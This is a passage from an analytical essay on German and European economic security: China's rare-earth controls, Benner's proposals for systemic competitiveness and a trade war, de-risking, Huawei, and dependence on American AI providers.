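German factories also depend on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, medical devices and weapons. China processes 91 per cent of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a licence even to resell goods in which rare earths made up 0.1 per cent of the value, and that arms makers would get no licences. Beijing suspended the new rules for a year after talks with the United States, but older controls stayed in force.

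Benner and his co-authors call the rules a "frontal attack" on European rearmament. They write that applicants have to reveal business secrets and cannot easily build up stocks. American export controls, by contrast, target particular high-tech products and have so far had limited effects on overall industrial production.

Accounts differ on how much damage China has already done, but the vulnerability is real under any of them. The article describes German production lines stopping in the autumn of 2025, after China blocked exports of chips from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned manufacturer based in the Netherlands. According to Rhodium Group, firms in other countries had to halt production, but German companies did not. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, writes in *The tightrope act in trade relations with China must succeed* that rare earth controls forced EU companies to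 shut down lines that autumn, but he does not say in which countries.

The article blames a "collective failure of German elites". China had made its intentions plain. It cut Japan off from rare earths in 2010 and published its industrial strategy, "Made in China 2025", in 2015. In 2020 Xi said China should make international production chains more dependent on it. German managers still believed China could only copy, and board members of large companies thought in the short term and took the profits while they lasted. Family-owned firms, which plan further ahead, were among the first to raise the alarm.

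Wessling and Bartsch judge the companies less harshly. In their view, the companies took China's ambitions seriously but doubted that it could achieve them within ten years. That forecasting error is more forgivable than arrogance, but it explains the carmakers' position in 2015 better than their position now. Benner and his co-authors cite BMW's head of procurement, who concluded even after the Nexperia affair that the company should buy more chips from China because they were cheap. Lange also holds companies responsible, and supports requiring them to have at least two suppliers for every component.

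### Defeatism and open markets

Benner and his co-authors reject two responses. The first, which they call defeatism, is the belief that Europe cannot resist China's industrial power and should settle for a minor place in a world centred on China. Their example is the economist Isabella Weber, whom they quote as seeing a "chance" for Europe to accept its own "peripheralization". They answer her with a joke about virtuous self-abandonment and don't quote enough of her argument for readers to judge her reasons.

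Daniel Marwecki, a political scientist in Hong Kong, urges Europe and the United States to manage their decline with dignity, according to Table.Media's *World order* (2026). But like Benner, he also wants a smart industrial policy and partnerships with countries such as India. Eco-Business' *Can Europe and China forge a climate connection?* argues on climate grounds that Europe should "find common cause with China on clean trade and investment" instead of defending its industries. Benner and his co-authors partly agree. They would tolerate dependence on Chinese solar panels if the critical components are secure, but they expect voters to abandon climate policy if it brings Europe no jobs.

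The second response is to make Germany more competitive by cutting red tape, energy costs and barriers within the EU. The authors support these measures but think they are not enough against a state that subsidises its exporters. They accuse the economist Veronika Grimm, a member of the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, of calling unconditionally for "open markets". Chancellor Friedrich Merz wrote in *Foreign Affairs*: "We do not believe in tariffs and protectionism but in free trade." The authors call this dishonest because he had backed a preference for German and European steel in public contracts in November 2025.

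Grimm's position belongs to ordoliberalism, the German school of economics whose adherents want the state to set fair rules for competition and otherwise stay out of the market. They have a serious case against tariffs, which raise costs for every firm and household that buys the imports, and governments tend to protect whoever lobbies hardest. The article does not estimate those costs. The disagreement is more about how to respond to Chinese competition than about whether it is a problem, since the council on which Grimm sits also warned in November 2025 about increasingly strong Chinese competitors.

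Wessling and Bartsch report that German companies with business in China increasingly ask to be "left alone". In a survey by the German Chamber of Commerce in China, 68 per cent favoured joint research and development with Chinese partners, and 40 per cent reported that know-how flowed from China to Germany. These firms fear falling behind if they cut themselves off from the places where the new technology is made. However, the survey covered companies already in China, and their interests may differ from those of workers in Germany. Rhodium Group notes that carmakers now have to reinvest their Chinese profits in China instead of sending them home.

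Business is also more divided than this suggests. The head of the chemicals company BASF, which is investing billions in China, has urged the EU to protect its industry. The machinery association VDMA wants rules that favour European content. In June 2025 the union IG Metall discussed a paper that warned of deindustrialisation, so one of the groups Benner regretted not reaching had come to a similar view.

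### Systemic competitiveness

As an alternative, Benner and his co-authors propose *Systemwettbewerbsfähigkeit* (systemic competitiveness), an economic model that secures prosperity and security in competition with rival systems. When Merz was preparing to take office in 2025, Benner and Hensing had already argued that his idea of competitiveness was outdated. Ordinary competitiveness policy focuses on whether German firms can make better or cheaper products. Benner and his co-authors would also consider whether a foreign government can stop production, and whether Germany would still have the industries it needs in a crisis.

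The authors want Germany to reduce its dependencies, protect core industries and invest in new ones. They would save old industries only where these promise future value, higher productivity or greater resilience. They do not want Europe to make everything itself. They oppose a blanket "Buy European" rule and prefer reciprocal deals with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and other middle powers (influential states that are not superpowers). They concede the irony that freeing Germany from Chinese state capitalism requires more intervention by the German state.

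Benner and his co-authors also disagree with Merz on batteries. In Beijing in February 2026, Merz invited Chinese companies to create jobs in Germany, where the battery maker CATL already has a plant in Thuringia. Supporters hope that German firms will learn from such plants, as Chinese firms once learned from German ones. Benner and his co-authors doubt that Beijing will allow this and would prefer cooperation with South Korean and Japanese companies. Wessling and Bartsch, who are more open to Chinese plants, also find it unclear how Germany would ensure that local firms benefit.

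The proposal is still more a set of criteria than a plan. It has no list of industries, no budget and no way to stop a declining industry from presenting itself as essential. On raw materials, the three authors later went further in *Internationale Politik*, arguing that attempts to reduce dependence on rare earths had failed and that the government must do more to shape the market. That makes sense, because a mine or refinery outside China will struggle to find investors if Chinese suppliers can undercut it at any time.

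### A trade war with China

Benner extended this argument in *The Coming Clash Between China and Europe*, published in Foreign Affairs in July 2026. Chinese consumers buy too little of what Chinese factories make, so Beijing needs customers abroad, and Europe is the last large, rich market that is wide open. Benner expects Europe's car, machinery, chemical and pharmaceutical industries to suffer together if the market stays open, but Beijing will retaliate if Europe closes it even partly, probably by withholding materials and components.

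The subtitle is that a trade war "can't be avoided", but the text calls one "a real possibility" and a negotiated settlement the preferred outcome. A settlement would require China to raise demand at home, end unfair subsidies and let its currency rise. Benner sees no sign that it will do so without pressure. The Centre for European Reform's *China shock 2.0*, published in May 2026, supports his pessimism. It finds that China is holding its currency down and could plausibly sustain an external surplus of 10 per cent of its GDP, twice the 2025 level. But if China can sustain such a surplus for years, it may be harder to pressure than Benner hopes.

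Benner writes that a general tariff would be the cleanest answer, but that some member states would block it for fear of Chinese retaliation. He therefore adopts the analyst Andrew Small's idea of a "swarm" of smaller measures: limits on import surges, more subsidy investigations, restrictions in public procurement and systematic safety checks. Beijing would find many scattered measures harder to answer than one big tariff. Europe should, he argues, coordinate them with countries such as Japan, Brazil and Turkey, and compensate members that China singles out for punishment. It could also threaten to restrict aircraft parts and the servicing of chip-making machines.

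Political support had grown since February. France had proposed protection equivalent to a tariff of about 30 per cent, and Merz had signalled he was ready to act. In June every EU leader except Spain's asked the European Commission for options. Rhodium Group had argued that China has little reason to restrain its exports unless Europe can credibly threaten to close its market.

Benner admits that Europe could lose a trade war with China. China might cut off key inputs, factories would stop, and voters unwilling to bear the cost would force their governments to give in. He considers this risk better than letting the industrial base waste away. But he does not estimate what a trade war would cost or how long European factories could run without Chinese materials, and the case for starting one depends heavily on both.

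## Technology, AI and European sovereignty

Benner wants Europe to be able to withhold aircraft parts and the servicing of chip-making machines from China, because China cannot easily replace them. In other technologies Europe is itself vulnerable to pressure, and much of GPPi's recent work concerns what to do about that. The institute's early approach to the subject was less adversarial.

### From digital debates to economic security

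The Transatlantic Digital Debates were a GPPi fellowship programme for groups of 18 young professionals from Germany and the United States, who met for two one-week sessions. According to GPPi's *Economic Security & Critical Technologies*, they discussed how AI and automation were changing the economy, and how authoritarian countries try to steer the global rules for the internet and data. They also discussed online platforms, including their handling of personal data, disinformation and corporate power.

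The German government's Transatlantic Program supported the debates with money from the European Recovery Program, a fund that dates back to the Marshall Plan. Microsoft gave additional support, but GPPi does not say how much. Critics of project funding worry most that awkward subjects will be left off the agenda, but these debates were partly about companies like Microsoft.

The programme has ended, and GPPi now groups its technology work under economic security. This work starts from the observation that states weaponise other countries' dependence on them for anything from raw materials to advanced semiconductors. GPPi names both China's rise and Donald Trump's agenda as challenges to the post-Cold War economic order. The United States, once the partner in the debates, is now part of the problem GPPi studies. The work also covers a wider range of technologies, with one project on Germany's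 place in neurotechnology (devices that record or influence brain activity).

The German Foreign Office, the Otto Wolff Foundation and the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation have funded the recent work. GPPi also advises companies and industry associations, which have a stake in which technologies the German government classifies as critical.

### Huawei and the 5G network

The dispute over Huawei made dependence on a foreign supplier a mainstream political issue in Germany. In early 2019 the United States indicted the company and pressed its allies to drop it. ChinaFile's *What Do the Huawei Indictments Mean for the Future of Global Tech?* (2019) notes that officials in the United States and Europe cited Chinese laws to argue that Beijing could use private companies for its own ends. One of these, the 2017 intelligence law, requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence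 work.

A 5G network is harder to check than a delivery of machines because much of it is software, which the manufacturer keeps updating for years. Inspectors who find nothing wrong today know little about the next update. A supplier could use its access to spy. It could also stop sending updates and spare parts during a crisis, even if the equipment has no hidden flaw.

On the other side, Huawei's equipment was good and cheap, German operators had already installed a lot of it, and nobody had publicly shown that the company had spied through German networks. A 2021 law let the interior ministry forbid components from untrustworthy suppliers. In July 2024 the operators agreed with the government to remove Huawei's components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace its management software in the access network, the part with the antennas, by the end of 2029.

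Benner probably had this outcome in mind when he complained that Huawei had kept a large share of the network. The settlement reduces the risk of spying more than it reduces dependence on Huawei, because an operator with thousands of Huawei antennas still needs the company's parts.

### De-risking in two directions

The EU's general answer to such problems is de-risking, or reducing dangerous economic and technological dependencies on a country without ending trade with it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, popularised the term in 2023, and the German government adopted it in its China strategy that year. The term has the same weakness as "responsibility", the word Benner attacked in 2019, because hardly anyone is against reducing risk.

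In "Time to Get Serious with 'De-Risking'", an article for IP Quarterly, Benner and Hensing argued for a more demanding form of de-risking. They wanted the debate to focus on technologies essential for modernising China's military, and they wanted Germany and Europe to reduce their own dependencies more decisively at the same time.

The first demand concerns what Europe supplies to China, and the second concerns what it buys there. Strictly speaking, only the second is de-risking, because a German laser that ends up in a Chinese weapon creates a security problem for Germany but doesn't make it dependent on anyone.

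A short list of militarily useful technologies is easier to enforce than a ban on high technology in general, and it leaves most trade alone, but it is hard to draw up. The same chips can run a chatbot or analyse pictures from a spy satellite, and Beijing has an explicit policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities. A strict test of military use could therefore cover most advanced computing and much of the joint research that German firms in China say they want, while a loose one would catch little beyond weapons parts.

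A country that restricts technology while it still needs the other side's goods invites retaliation. China, for example, blocked Nexperia's chips after the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner. Benner and Hensing recommend imposing controls and replacing suppliers at the same time. Because a government can impose controls within weeks but may need years to replace a supplier, this probably means accepting a period in which Europe has provoked China and is still exposed to it.

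European export controls also depend on American ones. According to a commentary published by GPPi, a struggle over Beijing's access to American high technology lies behind the drama around Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and the debate is likely to intensify. If Washington loosens its controls, a strict European list could cost European firms sales without keeping much technology from China's army.

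### A council for economic security

Germany's ministries are not well organised for such decisions. The economics ministry oversees exports, the interior ministry judges network suppliers and the Foreign Office deals with Beijing. The constitution lets ministers run their own departments, and in a coalition they often belong to rival parties.

Benner, Hensing and Klumpp addressed this problem in "Updating Germany's Security Apparatus", which IP Quarterly published in 2025 while Merz was forming his government. They wanted Germany to create a National Security Council focused mainly on technology and economic security. Germany's existing Federal Security Council mostly dealt with arms exports.

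A council that meets only in emergencies will act too late on most technology problems. When a car factory stops for lack of a chip, decisions about purchasing, research funding or the approval of a takeover might have prevented it years earlier. That is a good reason to put such matters on the council's regular agenda.

A council cannot make coalition partners agree, though, and ministers would bring with them the pressures that Benner blamed for the Huawei decision. It might still force them to weigh the security risk openly before they treat a contract as ordinary business. One drawback is that outsiders find it harder to check a company's claim to be essential once subsidies become a matter of national security.

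The previous government had dropped plans for a council because the Chancellery and the Foreign Office could not agree on where to put it. Merz had campaigned for one, his party took both offices, and his cabinet set it up in August 2025. Its existence is therefore poor evidence of Benner's influence. He and his co-authors added the emphasis on technology.

### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

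The same three men make up the team of GPPi's *Toward Technological Sovereignty* project, which runs from January to December 2026. Its premise is that AI, biotechnology and quantum technologies are changing the foundations of prosperity and security while the world divides into increasingly distinct technology spheres. According to the project description, Germany and Europe have become more aware of this but in many fields still lack clear priorities and convincing ideas for managing their dependencies.

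Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state or the EU to act on its own judgment in key technologies. It does not require self-sufficiency, which would mean making everything at home. If a country imports all its chips from several friendly countries and makes a component they cannot do without, no single government can easily dictate to it. A country that makes its own chips but relies on one foreign supplier for the chemicals may be in a weaker position.

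The idea is close to Reinicke's operational sovereignty, which he, Benner and Witte had hoped to restore through networks. The new project relies more on partnerships between selected states. It aims to deepen cooperation with middle powers, above all the United Kingdom, India and Brazil, and to work out how to handle the changing relationship with the United States. GPPi plans bilateral meetings, exchanges at events such as the Munich Security Conference, and sessions in Berlin for officials, companies and researchers.

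Middle powers make attractive partners because none is strong enough to dominate Germany, and all have reason to fear pressure from Washington or Beijing. But many of them rely on the same American cloud services and Chinese materials as Germany. Together they can bargain harder and share the cost of alternatives, but they cannot supply each other with what they all lack. India and Brazil also belong to the BRICS group with China and may not want to choose a side. The project description does not specify what each partner would contribute.

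The Foreign Office funds the project and has a stake in the result, because one of the project's aims is to advance "tech foreign policy", which gives the ministry a larger role. But Benner has not simply argued his funder's case, since he has also argued for a National Security Council, which gives the Chancellery more say over matters that the Foreign Office would like to lead.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

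In the project, AI is one of several technologies that give power to those who have them. The concern is who owns the best systems, who may use them and who can cut others off. A different concern is that AI may be dangerous whoever owns it, for example because it helps someone build a weapon or acts in ways its developers did not intend.

The second concern reached a wide public in September 2026, when the head of the American AI company Anthropic called for better control and slower development of powerful models across the industry, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) responded in nine statements, published as *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is Slower AI Research Needed?"). They favoured regulating and evaluating the models, and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

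GPPi lists the commentary "Wir überlassen die gefährlichste Technologie der Welt privaten Laboren" ("We are leaving the world's most dangerous technology to private labs"), which blames Trump and the American technology elite for opposing any effective control, even as scepticism about AI becomes mainstream. GPPi names no author for this or most other entries in the list, including Benner's own article in *Foreign Affairs*, so the commentary is better attributed to GPPi than to him.

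Benner's articles with Hensing and Klumpp are about who controls technology. They discuss what China's army could do with a technology, what a foreign government could withhold, and which German ministers should decide. These questions apply to AI as much as to chips, but answering them does little to make AI systems themselves safer.

The two concerns can justify opposite policies. A European model could be as dangerous as an American one, and if the leading companies are already moving too fast, a new competitor gives them another reason to hurry. But a government that depends entirely on foreign developers is in a weak position to insist on safety tests. The AI Act gives the EU some leverage, because companies that want European customers have to follow European rules, but only as long as the EU is willing to enforce those rules against American companies.

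That may bring it into conflict with Washington. SWP (2025) described a new pact between Trump and the technology companies, and argued that the industry matters to him because it could use its power at home to resist his policies and because it is an essential basis of American power over other states. If this is right, Europeans cannot treat the companies' power and the American government's as separate problems.

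### The case for American partners

Europe's debate about technological sovereignty is now largely about dependence on the United States, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*. Washington's AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to GPPi's summary, the plan is also meant to spread American technology at every layer of the AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications, and to keep other countries from turning to rivals, chiefly China.

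In June 2026 the EU presented a Technological Sovereignty Package. As the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* explains, it includes a proposed law that would rate the sovereignty and security of cloud and AI systems on four levels. The law is meant to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public services, which is essentially the old argument about Huawei applied to companies from an allied country.

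The American government restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 and took 18 days to fully lift the restrictions, according to *Dependence by Design*, a briefing by the advisory firm Agora Strategy. Kaufmann (2026) wrote in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* that access to AI models had become a matter of national security as well as economic autonomy.

Another commentary on GPPi's list, also without a named author, nevertheless favours working with the United States. "Europäische KI-Souveränität: Warum der Weg über die USA führt" ("European AI sovereignty: why the path leads through the USA") argues that reliable relationships with the leading American companies are the most realistic way for Europe to gain more freedom to act, while it also builds on its own strengths in AI. The argument has force because American firms dominate the field. A European company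 or ministry that waits for an equally good European model may fall behind on work it could have done with an American one.

Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* takes the opposite side, arguing that Europe should lead the way to an alternative to the American and Chinese stacks. This would increase competition and give other countries a choice in keeping with democratic norms. The paper quotes Cristina Caffarra, a leading advocate of European AI sovereignty, as saying that Europeans would never accept foreign control of most of their roads, water and electricity. The comparison is fair on control, but Europe already has that infrastructure and would have to build much of an AI stack while American companies keep improving theirs.

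The project Benner works on falls somewhere between these positions, since it seeks new partners without giving up on the American relationship. American companies are hard to call reliable because, even if they promise to keep serving their European customers, they cannot guarantee that their government will let them. They can at least challenge their government in independent courts, which Huawei cannot do in China, but a court case may take longer than a hospital or an army can wait.

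European countries would be safer if the United States also needed something from them. DGAP (2025) recommended that Germany develop indispensable technologies to strengthen its position within the Western technology stack, while shaping a European approach to AI with democratic foundations. Germany already has one such technology, the mirrors Zeiss makes for the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, including those American AI companies depend on. But the light source in these machines comes from California, so Washington could also stop their production.
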